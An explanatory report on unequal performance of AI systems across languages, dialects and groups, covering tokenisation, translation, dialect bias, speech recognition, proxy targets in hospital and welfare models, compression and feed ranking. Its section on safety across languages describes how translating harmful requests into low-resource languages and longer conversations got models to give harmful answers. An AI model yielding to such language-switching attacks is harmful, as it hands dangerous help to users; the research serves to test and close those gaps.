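| German | 135 | 6.0% |
| Tamil | 85 | 0.049% |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010% |
| Kinyarwanda | 13 | 0.003% |

Software assigns each page to a language and probably undercounts languages that don't use the Latin alphabet. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) counts sites instead of pages and puts English at 49.5% in August 2026. English is over-represented by either count, since only about 18.5% of the world's people speak it, according to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026).

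The number of people who speak a language is a poor predictor of how much they publish in it. Tagalog has so few pages partly because the Philippine web is mostly in English. In a small language, a few institutions can supply much of the text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found 991,000 pages from Serbian state media in one multilingual training collection, although only 6.6 million people live in Serbia.

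A crawler finds pages by following links, but it can't fetch them all. Common Crawl gives priority to sites with high harmonic centrality, a score that is higher for sites that can be reached from many others in a few clicks. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026) simulated a crawler with enough budget for 10% of the pages. Choosing sites by centrality reached about half as many top-level domains (endings such as .com or .ph) as choosing at random. Common Crawl has tried to compensate by starting crawls from millions of addresses in 130 less-represented languages. Vaughan, one of its engineers, reports that 67 volunteers have contributed over 4,700 more addresses, which is still very few compared with a crawl of two billion pages.

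Developers then filter out much of what the crawler saved. Some filters are simple rules. *FineWeb2* (2025), a method for preparing web text in many languages, requires at least 50 words per page in every language but adjusts its limits on average word length, because a limit that suits English would discard normal text in a language with long compound words. Other filters are classifiers that score a page's quality, often after training on English examples. Their scores for other languages are inconsistent. One that Ostendorff tested, DCLM, gave English sites a median score of 0.0005 and other sites 0.29, while a classifier from the Nemotron-CC collection gave English sites 0.49 and other sites 0.37. Within English, filters that use Wikipedia as the standard for good text tend to favour writing from wealthy, educated and urban areas.

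Filters meant to remove offensive text can also remove a disproportionate share of a community's writing. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, compared two versions of C4, a widely used collection of web pages, one of which excludes pages containing any word on a block list. The block list removed about 8% of all pages, reducing the total from 395 million to 365 million, but it removed 37% of the pages that software identified as African American English, reducing them from about 447,000 to 281,000.

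After the main training, developers often tune a language model using a reward model, a second system that learns from people's ratings to predict which answers people would prefer and scores answers automatically. Widely spoken languages get more of this tuning. Burkert and colleagues put ten of their 30 languages in a top group that receives dedicated tuning from every major laboratory. For the other languages, developers often have to use translation instead of local raters. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports that the multilingual data behind recent moderation tools relies heavily on machine translation of English safety data. Judgements about what counts as harmful may therefore carry over from English too.

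### Tokenisation

A language model doesn't read letters or words. A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into units called tokens, using a fixed vocabulary of character sequences that were common in some sample of text. If the sample was mostly English, frequent English words get a token each, while words in other languages break into fragments. Here is one sentence in English and Swahili, with invented cuts:

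| Language | Tokens | Count |
|---|---|---|
| English | The · children · are · going · to · school | 6 |
| Swahili | W · ato · to · wan · aen · da · shu · le · ni | 9 |

The tokenisation premium *P* is the number of tokens in the other language divided by the number for the same content in English, here 9/6 = 1.5. Providers charge by the token, so the Swahili text costs 1.5 times as much to process. At $2.50 per million tokens, a document that costs $2.50 in English would cost $3.75 in Swahili. A model also has a context window, the maximum number of tokens *W* that it can work with at once. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) estimates how much content fits as

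$$W_{\text{effective}} = \frac{W}{P}$$

With *P* = 1.5, a window of 120,000 tokens holds only as much Swahili content as 80,000 tokens of English.

Real premiums can be far higher. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compared translated sentences in 200 languages and found that the tokeniser used by the early models GPT-2 and GPT-3 gave Shan, a language of Myanmar, a premium of 19. Script strongly affects the premium. Small languages written in the Latin alphabet often had low premiums, and rewriting Tamasheq, a Saharan language, in Latin letters sharply reduced its premium.

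Newer tokenisers have narrowed this gap, but unevenly. Burkert and colleagues found that Google's needs at most 3.4 times as many tokens per character as it does for English in any of their 30 languages, while Mistral's and NVIDIA's need 10 to 13 times as many for the worst-served languages. These ratios are only a rough guide to how many tokens the same content needs, because characters carry different amounts of meaning in different scripts. Comparing providers on the same text is more reliable, and a job in Khmer can take about six times as many tokens with one tokeniser as with another. A low count can also mean that the tokeniser has lost content. *Inherited Weights* (2026) found that the tokeniser of a Brazilian model replaced up to half of the text in some non-Latin scripts with a marker for unknown characters.

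Balancing the sample would not remove the premiums entirely. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) describes about 7,000 tokenisers, each built for one of 97 languages. Large differences between languages remained even with equal amounts of data and equal vocabulary sizes. Choosing a suitable vocabulary size for each language reduced these differences, as did allowing tokens to span spaces.

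### Language skills and local knowledge

Burkert and colleagues tested how well 53 models handle 29 languages by having them translate English sentences into each language and back again. Three judge models then scored how much of the meaning was preserved, from 0 to 1. German averaged 0.88 and Fijian 0.29. Across the languages, the score correlated at 0.86 with the logarithm of the language's share of Common Crawl.

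This gap has narrowed. Between models released in May 2024 and June 2026, the average for the ten least-resourced languages rose from 0.33 to 0.51, while the average for the best-resourced group rose from 0.82 to 0.85. The best recent models reach about 0.74 in the least-resourced group. The gap narrowed partly because the best-resourced group had little room to improve, but the improvement in the least-resourced group is still a real gain for users.

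Knowledge of a place is a separate matter. Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026), in *NaijaFacts*, put 100 questions about population and health statistics to eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. They asked each question about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, in English and four languages spoken in Nigeria. Average accuracy in English and Yorùbá was:

| Language of the question | About the US | About the UK | About Nigeria |
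|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.2% | 49.2% | 20.1% |
| Yorùbá | 26.6% | 27.5% | 11.2% |

Afolabi and colleagues conclude that missing knowledge matters more than language. In English, models score about 30 points lower on questions about Nigeria than on questions about the US or UK, whereas switching from English to Yorùbá lowers scores on the Nigerian questions by 9 points. Language looks more important when the drop is measured proportionally, because asking in Yorùbá reduces the number of correct answers by 44% to 47% whichever country the questions concern. The drop on Nigerian questions is only 9 points mainly because the models answered few of them correctly in English.

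The strongest models have narrowed the accuracy gap between languages much more than the knowledge gap between countries. On Nigerian questions, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 lost 14% to 35% of their English accuracy when the questions were in Yorùbá, while three other large models lost 67% to 88%. The same three answered 66% to 79% of the American and British questions correctly in English, but no model exceeded 31% on the Nigerian questions in any language.

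Letting the models answer in English when the question was in a Nigerian language changed average accuracy by less than two points. Afolabi and colleagues infer that the models lack the facts. The experiment rules out trouble with writing the answer, but the models may still have misunderstood the question, which was in Yorùbá. The test also covers a narrow set of facts, since 81 of the Nigerian items come from a single survey report.

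The knowledge gap also depends on the kind of fact. In Afolabi and colleagues' larger set of English questions about all 54 African countries, the best model scored 98% on politics and 96% on culture but only 26% on statistics. Afri-MCQA, an earlier test of everyday culture in 15 African languages, found that language was the main obstacle. These results could both be true if the web describes African food and festivals well in English but rarely repeats the figures in a national health survey.

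### Safety behaviour across languages

In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated unsafe English requests into languages with little training data. The share that got past GPT-4's safeguards rose from under 1% to 79%, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*. Safety training has since closed much of this gap. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) cites a replication by Marx and Dunaiski in which translating a single request had largely stopped working. Longer conversations in the same languages still drew harmful answers 42% to 71% of the time, depending on the model and language. *PowerBench* (2026) reports that the replication found a significant effect of language in these conversations but not in single requests.

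Older open models, which anyone can keep using, still have some of the original weakness. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) put 75 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. The model gave no unsafe answers in English but gave 35 in 375 attempts across Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Software did the translating and judging, so some of the 35 may be mistakes.

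*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) analysed 1.9 million responses from 61 configurations of closed models in ten languages and found that 22 of the configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. Those models may have seemed safer in low-resource languages only because they misunderstood dangerous requests and so couldn't help with them. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) examined the harmless answers of four fairly small models and found that 70% were real refusals in English, compared with 23% to 61% in six other languages. Many of the remaining answers were unusable text or deflections about the language. A test that counts only harmful answers would score all of these as safe.

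One possible reason for the gaps is that safety training in English doesn't fully carry over to other languages. *PowerBench* reports a study in which four open models internally represented the meaning of harmful requests in four African languages, but the requests did not trigger the refusal mechanism the models had learned in English. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found a similar disconnect, including for requests rewritten to fit local culture, but describes its evidence as correlational.

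Safety also depends on local norms about what is harmful. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) tested safety filters against policies grounded in African cultures and found that every family of filters scored highest when everything was in English. A developer who tests only the English version would therefore overestimate how well a filter works for the people the policies describe.

### African American English

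Language models can treat some speakers of a language unfairly even when training data in that language is plentiful. African American English has its own consistent grammar, including the habitual "be" ("He be driving", meaning he often drives) and sentences without a linking verb ("He at home"). In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues tested whether language models judge people by such features. The models gave comparatively positive descriptions of African Americans when a prompt named them, but produced negative stereotypes when only the dialect implied the writer's race. The contrast was greatest in the newer models of the time that developers had tuned on human feedback, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, according to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026).

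Newer models show the same prejudice. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found it in both open and closed models, and it grew when a model compared texts in the two dialects directly. That matters for tasks such as ranking applicants, where a model sees several people's writing at once. But the experiments measured which stereotypes a model associates with a text, and it is still uncertain how much these affect actual hiring decisions.

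Reward models may contribute to this unevenness. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found that their accuracy was 4% lower on average for African American English than for mainstream English. *Dialect vs Demographics* reports that they often prefer mainstream English, and a chatbot tuned with such a reward model learns to steer conversations toward it.

Deas and colleagues examined 12 collections of training text. In most of them, African American English appeared in 0.007% to 0.18% of documents, and in a collection restricted to educational pages, it appeared in 0.0009%. Of 16 automatic filters, 13 were more likely to keep mainstream English than African American English. The percentages are probably too high. Three annotators who speak the dialect read 1,054 of the C4 texts that software had identified as containing it, and at every level of the software's confidence, they found identifiable features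 of the dialect in fewer than half. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names.

The annotators thought that 51% of the genuine-looking texts in the filtered version of C4 were unlikely to come from a native speaker of the dialect. Some were posts by company accounts imitating it. The annotators also judged about a quarter of the texts to be stereotyped or harmful, but this figure is weak evidence because they agreed with one another no more often than chance would predict.

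### Speech recognition

Voice software can also fail when it turns speech into text, which it must do before a model can respond. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number the person said. In 2020 Koenecke and colleagues tested products from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft and found roughly double the error rate for speakers of African American English, as *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) recounts.

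*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) repeated the comparison with recordings from the Pacific Northwest of the United States:

| System | White | African American | Chicano | Yakama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7% | 9% | 13% | 12% |
| Apple | 14% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| Google | 16% | 26% | 21% | 23% |
| IBM | 21% | 21% | 35% | 23% |

On average, the software got 20% of African American speakers' words wrong and 15% of white speakers'. The gap was smaller than in 2020, but the speakers and recordings were different, so this doesn't show that the technology became fairer. The gap also varied by company. IBM's system did equally badly for white and African American speakers and far worse for Chicano speakers. Amazon's system made fewer errors for every group than any other company's system made for white speakers.

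*This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) attributes the disparities mainly to training on recordings of Standard American English from disproportionately white speakers. Besides having difficulty with pronunciation, systems misread or ignore the habitual "be". Because they use context to guess each word, one mistake can cause others nearby.

### Weighing the explanations

Scarce data is the best explanation for poor translation and missing facts, but the amount of web text is only one factor. Maltese has about the same share of Common Crawl as Kinyarwanda and still scored around 0.74 in Burkert and colleagues' translation test. As an official EU language, it benefits from carefully translated documents and public investment. Nigerian Pidgin has only about 1,600 Wikipedia articles, yet asking in Pidgin lowered scores on Nigerian questions by less than three points, because a model can apply much of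 what it learned from English. For a similar reason, training on men's chest X-rays helped models diagnose women.

Scarcity explains dialect prejudice less well. A model trained on too little African American English should misunderstand it, but scarcity alone gives no particular reason to expect the model to associate the writer with negative traits. Caricatured or hostile training text is a plausible source of those associations. Deas and colleagues didn't train a model on a corrected collection, though, so the causal link is unproven.

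Later training seems to determine how much of the prejudice is visible. Human feedback made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 speak well of African Americans when they were explicitly mentioned, but it didn't remove the judgements triggered by dialect. I think the most likely explanation is that the associations come from the text the models first learned from and that raters corrected only what they could recognise. Later training also mainly explains the safety gaps between languages, since more of it in other languages largely closed the gap for single requests.

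### What extra data and tuning have changed

General improvements in models have helped speakers of smaller languages, even without work aimed at those languages. Burkert and colleagues compared models with and without a reasoning mode, which lets a model work through a problem before answering. Reasoning improved translation in all 27 comparisons, by 0.05 on average.

Targeted tuning has a more mixed record. Afolabi and colleagues tested two small models adapted for African languages. One of them, N-ATLaS, was trained on about 200,000 examples each in Igbo, Hausa and Yorùbá. Its developers' evaluators rated its Igbo above its Yorùbá, but it answered only 6% of the Nigerian questions correctly in Igbo, compared with 12% in Hausa and 8% in Yorùbá. Examples that teach a model to write fluent Igbo may not contain facts about Nigeria, such as its fertility rate. Both models were also 30 to 100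 times smaller than their large competitors. Without results for the same models before adaptation, it is impossible to tell how much the tuning helped.

Adding text indiscriminately could worsen a model's coverage of dialects. In the filtered version of C4, about 12% of the documents that software labelled African American English overlapped with hip-hop lyrics, which are a poor guide to how people talk to a chatbot. Everyday conversations would be a better guide, but collecting them without the speakers' consent would put their privacy at risk. Speakers also may not want a chatbot to imitate them. Deas and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which African American users preferred replies in mainstream English, so a model may need to understand the dialect well without writing in it.

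## Systems built to cut costs or maximise average accuracy

When a system's objective puts people at a disadvantage, more data won't help them. Institutions often can't directly observe what they want to predict, so they train a model on something easier to measure. A hospital that wants to find its sickest patients may predict their bills instead. A welfare office looking for incorrect claims may predict which ones its investigators would have doubted, and an employer looking for good workers may predict whom its managers would have hired. Cost-cutting can also do harm later, when a company shrinks a finished model to run it on cheaper hardware and checks only that average accuracy has not fallen.

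### Choosing a target

Call the quantity the institution wants *T* and the one it measures *M*. In the simplest case the two are proportional, but the ratio *k* differs between groups:

$$M = k_g\,T$$

If the institution selects everyone whose *M* is above a cut-off *c*, it selects members of group *g* only when

$$T > \frac{c}{k_g}$$

Suppose an insurer spends $1,000 a year per unit of medical need on patients in group A but only $800 on patients in group B, who find it harder to get appointments. It offers extra care to anyone a model predicts will cost more than $8,000 a year. Even if the model predicted every bill exactly, patients in group A would qualify with more than 8 units of need, while those in group B would have to have more than 10, a threshold 25% higher. Training the model on more patients from either group would not close this gap.

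This differs from label bias, because the bills are correct. Spending is a proxy here in the sense of a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. Hiding group membership from the model may not help either, because last year's bills are an obvious feature for predicting this year's and already reflect the lower spending on group B.

### A hospital risk score

The best-documented case is a commercial tool that American hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which offers dedicated nurses and extra appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, a 2019 paper by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, reported an industry estimate that such tools were applied to about 200 million people in the United States each year. This tool used insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year.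 At the hospital they studied, patients above the 97th percentile of the score automatically qualified for consideration, and doctors received a prompt to consider anyone above the 55th.

Spending was a plausible choice because sick people cost more on average, insurers already hold the figures, and the programme was meant partly to save money. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used tools, it also judged them by how well they predicted costs.

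Obermeyer and colleagues used the scores, bills and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients to compare people with equal scores. The tool predicted spending about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Tests of blood pressure, blood sugar and kidney function also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score, so the gap did not come only from how doctors record diagnoses.

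Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in medical costs per year than white patients. They had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of insurance can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest poor transport, competing demands from jobs and childcare, distrust of the health system and doctors' prejudices as possible causes, but did not measure how much each contributes.

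To estimate the effect on admissions, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally healthy. The Black share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The higher figure is a benchmark, since the simulation used health outcomes that no hospital could know in advance.

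A second experiment shows what a hospital could achieve by changing a model's target. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models that differed only in their target, and looked at the 3% of patients each ranked highest. "Avoidable" spending means spending on emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Target | Share of all spending | Share of avoidable spending | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients |
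|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from spending to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. Total spending was a questionable target even for a hospital that cared only about money, because care management works mainly by preventing emergencies. The model trained on avoidable spending identified more of that spending than the model trained on total spending, and it also selected more Black patients.

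Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had kept the number from each score band the same but picked the patients within it at random. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the figure to 29.2%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, its Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than its White patients. Changing the prediction target to a combination of health and cost, while keeping the same features and training process, reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This was a test on past records, and Obermeyer and colleagues only hoped to build the change into a future version. Researchers have since tried other ways to reduce racial disparities in medical algorithms. Some have removed race from formulas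 that include it, which could not have fixed this tool because it never used race, and others have recalibrated algorithms on more representative patients.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Choosing a better target is harder when an institution's only records come from its own suspicions. Amsterdam had this problem with Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications, despite trying to avoid the mistakes of other Dutch authorities. Rotterdam, for example, had used a model that ranked welfare recipients on their clothing and fluency in Dutch, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

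With Smart Check, Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer welfare applicants while catching a larger share of incorrect applications. The city expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The system used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims. Its designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity.

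Amsterdam trained its welfare fraud algorithm on 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy". City officials admitted that this label was open to subjective interpretation, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, and it covered much more than fraud. An advisory council that included welfare recipients estimated that about 3% of applications were fraudulent and called the whole project disproportionate.

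The city first tested the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, and investigators rechecked the flagged cases without any consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports obtained the results for Dutch citizens and others:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
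| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose to equalise the second measure, so that needless investigations would burden each group equally. Non-Dutch applicants did about 30% worse on that measure. Dutch applicants did worse on the last measure, because flags against them were more often mistaken. The figures imply that investigators judged 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones worth investigating. Because these rates differed, no imperfect model could have equalised every measure, which was also the problem in the dispute over COMPAS.

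To correct the bias, the city reweighted the training data by nationality. Among applications labelled investigation-worthy, it gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less. Among the other applications, it did the reverse. This weakened the statistical link between nationality and the label, so features that revealed nationality became less useful for predicting it. In tests on the old applications, the model now wrongly flagged almost the same share of both groups. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened, and the city had not checked for that.

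Smart Check then screened nearly 1,600 live applications between June and August 2023. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias also returned in the opposite direction. The first version had wrongly flagged men and non-Dutch applicants more often, but in the pilot women were 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The city ended the pilot that November, having spent roughly €500,000 on the project plus €35,000 on consultants.

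The model probably flagged too many people because more than half of its training cases were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports notes that a higher threshold would have easily fixed this, but it found no similarly simple explanation for the reversal. Weights that balance the errors on one year's applicants may not balance them on the next year's. Some of the change may also be chance, since a pilot of 1,600 applications contains few wrongly flagged people in each group.

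Stopping the pilot did not end the discrimination, because caseworkers took over again and the city's own analysis had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, told reporters that returning to caseworkers was also a decision. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, objected to the system's goal. According to the Pulitzer Center, he asked why Amsterdam didn't build a model to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

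### Making models smaller

Companies often save money by compressing a model after building it. Quantisation stores a neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, less precisely. With four bits per weight, for instance, each weight can take only 16 values. Pruning deletes the weights or layers that seem to matter least. Developers usually judge the compressed model by its average performance, which can hide large errors for a small group.

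In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) studied the effects of compression on a model that detects blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Pruning 95% of the model's weights lowered its accuracy only from 94.73% to 93.39%. But the rate at which it wrongly labelled people blond rose by 50% for men and 6% for women, relative to the original rates. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training images and blond women 14%. The researchers concluded that compression preserves average accuracy by sacrificing accuracy on rare cases.

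Their figures are less one-sided than that conclusion. The 50% rise in men wrongly labelled blond was from 0.9% to 1.4%. The share of blond people the model missed rose more for women, from 19% to 27%, than for men, from 63% to 68%. Overall error rose by about a quarter for both sexes. A shortage of blond men also can't directly explain mistakes about other men, who were plentiful in the dataset. Later tests in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) found notable increases in bias for certain protected characteristics only after 95% to 99.5% of the weights were removed.

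The evidence is clearer for languages. *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* (2025) measured how well models translated before and after quantisation. With one common four-bit method, Llama 3.1 8B lost the following on COMET, an automatic score of translation quality:

| Translation into English from | Points lost |
|---|---|
| French | 0.3 |
| Japanese | 1.5 |
| Bengali | 7.7 |
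| Malayalam | 9.7 |

Thomas (2026), in *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, compressed two models of about three billion weights to three bits per weight. Perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text, increased two to four times as much for other languages as for English. In general, the worse a model had been at a language before compression, the more its performance in that language dropped.

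Scarce training data only partly explains why compression harms some languages more than others. In *The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (2026), compressing a small Qwen model lowered its score by 3.6% on an exam in Chinese, one of its main training languages, but did not lower its score in English. Another factor is the sample text that many compression methods run through the model to decide which weights need the most protection. *Calibrating Beyond English* (2026) found that samples in other languages or a mixture of languages can give better results than English alone. This remedy is cheap, and it matters because people who work in low-resource languages often can't afford to run the full-sized models.

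Damage is harder to repair afterwards. Thomas added a small set of correcting weights for each language, each set making the model only 0.12% larger. These weights recovered 70% to 83% of the lost perplexity in languages with non-Latin scripts, but only 17% to 28% of the lost accuracy on exam questions. A repair can therefore restore most of the perplexity, the usual measure, and still leave most of the practical harm.

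Compression affects rare facts differently from rare languages. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) applied 11 compression methods to three language models with eight or nine billion weights. On one set of questions, the compressed models kept a larger share of their correct answers about obscure people and things than about famous ones, although they were still more accurate about the famous ones. This is possibly because the few obscure questions they had answered correctly before compression were easy to guess. The pattern was less consistent on a second set.

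Wu and colleagues also found that changes in stereotyping can cancel out in the average. On a test of gender stereotypes about jobs, one three-bit version of Llama chose the stereotyped answer about 6 percentage points more often for men and 4 points less often for women, while the overall score barely changed. Results for narrower groups are too noisy to draw much from. For example, a Qwen model's bias score for Down's syndrome rose by 37.5 points, but the margin of error ran from a fall of 17 points to a rise of 74.

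### Does fairness cost accuracy?

Many researchers argue that a fairer system must be a less accurate one. Let *F* be all the models a developer could build and *F*<sub>fair</sub> those that also satisfy some fairness rule. The lowest error among the fair models can't be below the lowest error among all of them:

$$\min_{f \in F_{\text{fair}}} E(f) \;\ge\; \min_{f \in F} E(f)$$

One argument is that making AI systems fairer in criminal justice reduces public safety, because the extra errors this causes include releasing people who go on to commit crimes.

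The inequality is correct, but its two sides can be equal. Emily Black and colleagues argued in 2024 that a prediction problem almost always has many equally accurate models, some less discriminatory than others. They think developers should have to look for the less discriminatory ones. Developers also don't always find the most accurate model, so it may be possible to improve both accuracy and fairness. In Rolf and colleagues' image tests, for example, worst-group training sometimes lowered overall error.

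The inequality also depends on how one measures error. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, point out that COMPAS predicts rearrest for any offence, whereas courts deciding whether to release someone mainly want to know about violent crime. Arrests also depend on where the police look. Suppose 30% of each of two groups reoffend, but the police arrest half of the reoffenders in one group and a quarter in the other. Then 15% of the first group and 7.5% of the second are rearrested, and a perfect predictor of rearrest would rate the first group twice as dangerous. Narrowing the gap between their scores would make the scores predict crime more accurately, even though they would predict arrests less accurately.

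There is good evidence of such a distortion for drug offences. Black people account for an estimated 12.5% of illegal drug users in the United States but 29% of drug arrests. For violent crime, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai rely partly on comparing arrests with convictions. This is weaker evidence because convictions also depend on prosecutors and courts.

Their experiment does not show that fairness came without a trade-off. They trained an ordinary statistical model on COMPAS's high-risk and low-risk ratings. Black defendants were 2.07 times as likely as others to be rated high-risk in the original data, and 2.66 times as likely in the model's predictions. A model can exaggerate a difference because it picks the likelier label for each person. If 60% of people with one set of features were rated high-risk, the model may rate all of them high-risk.

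They then searched for models that rated Black and other defendants high-risk at similar rates, and compared the fairest one with the standard model using records of who was rearrested within two years:

| Error | Group | Standard model | Fairest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated high-risk but not rearrested | Black | 63 | 2 |
| Rated high-risk but not rearrested | Others | 27 | 1 |
| Rated low-risk but rearrested | Black | 107 | 250 |
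| Rated low-risk but rearrested | Others | 124 | 171 |

Total errors rose from 321 to 424. The fairest model seems to have equalised the groups largely by rating hardly anyone high-risk, which spares people needless detention but makes the score nearly useless for identifying danger. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that rearrest is the wrong measure. That is a good reason to doubt the size of the loss in accuracy, but nobody has records of undetected crime, so they can't show from their data that no accuracy was lost.

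### Wrong targets and real trade-offs

Measuring accuracy against what the institution actually wants distinguishes a wrong target from a real trade-off. The hospital model trained on illness looks worse than the one trained on spending when both are tested on spending, because its highest-ranked patients account for 12.1% of costs instead of 16.5%. It does better when both are tested on illness, so a hospital that wants to help the sickest patients gives up nothing by using it.

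Other conflicts would remain even if a system had a perfect target. If two groups actually submit incorrect applications at different rates, a city with an imperfect model has to choose which kind of error to equalise, as Amsterdam did. The single cut-off in the screening example forced a similar choice. A company that compresses a translation model saves memory and electricity, but the model translates less well for Malayalam speakers. Better calibration text can reduce this loss, though paying to run a larger model may preserve the most quality.

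In lending, the available data often can't show which kind of case it is. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai describe an earlier study by Zou and Khern-am-nuai, who trained a model on American mortgage decisions from 2019 and then adjusted it for fairness. Approvals rose from 4,722 to 12,494 for Black applicants and by 6% for everyone else, while overall accuracy fell by about three percentage points. The number of wrong approvals also rose steeply, but the data recorded only lenders' decisions, so a "wrong" approval meant approving someone a lender had refused. Some of those applicants would have defaulted and others would have repaid in full, so without repayment records nobody can say how much the fairer model would have cost lenders.

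## Engagement ranking in social media feeds

Social media companies have the same problem as the hospital that predicted bills instead of illness. They promise people posts worth seeing, but they can't observe what a post is worth to someone. Most instead predict engagement, which is measured by actions such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. Engagement often reflects interest, but it also rises when a post makes someone angry enough to argue. A company that sells advertising earns more when people stay longer for either reason.

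### How a feed scores posts

xAI's *x algorithm*, the description that accompanies the public code for X's "For You" feed, sets out the usual sequence. The system gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. A model then predicts how likely this user is to take each of several actions on each post. The score of post *i* for user *u* is the weighted sum of those probabilities:

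$$S(u,i) = \sum_a w_a\, P(a \mid u, i)$$

The company chooses the weight *w* for each action *a*, and the feed shows the highest-scoring posts first. Suppose that a user's feed has two candidates. Post 1 is a friend's holiday photo and post 2 is an insult aimed at the user's political party. The probabilities are invented:

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score with both weights at 1 | Score with replies weighted 10 |
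|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.54 |

The photo ranks first when likes and replies have equal weight, but the same predictions put the insult first when replies count ten times as much as likes. Any reply weight above 1.5 times that of likes is enough to reverse the order.

Platforms' ranking systems predict different user actions. In April 2023 Twitter's system predicted ten actions, including staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. TikTok's reportedly predicted viewing time, likes and comments (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023).

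### What X has published

Twitter released part of its ranking code in 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company. That version gave a predicted reply 27 times the weight of a predicted retweet, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. Social Media Today reports that the company withheld some elements and did not keep the code up to date, although Musk had promised to.

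On 13 August 2026, X (formerly Twitter) added the weights it actually uses and the code that filters posts, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like"). X also began testing a tool that shows users any labels limiting the reach of their posts.

JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an outside reading of the August code, describes a system that narrows a few thousand candidate posts to 50 and shows the user 35. The model makes about sixty predictions for each post, including how many seconds the user will spend on it. A reply has a weight of 5 and a like has a weight of 0.5, the same ratio as in the invented example.

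X has kept changing the weights since. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, listed the values in a release from early December 2026:

| Predicted action | August | Early December |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
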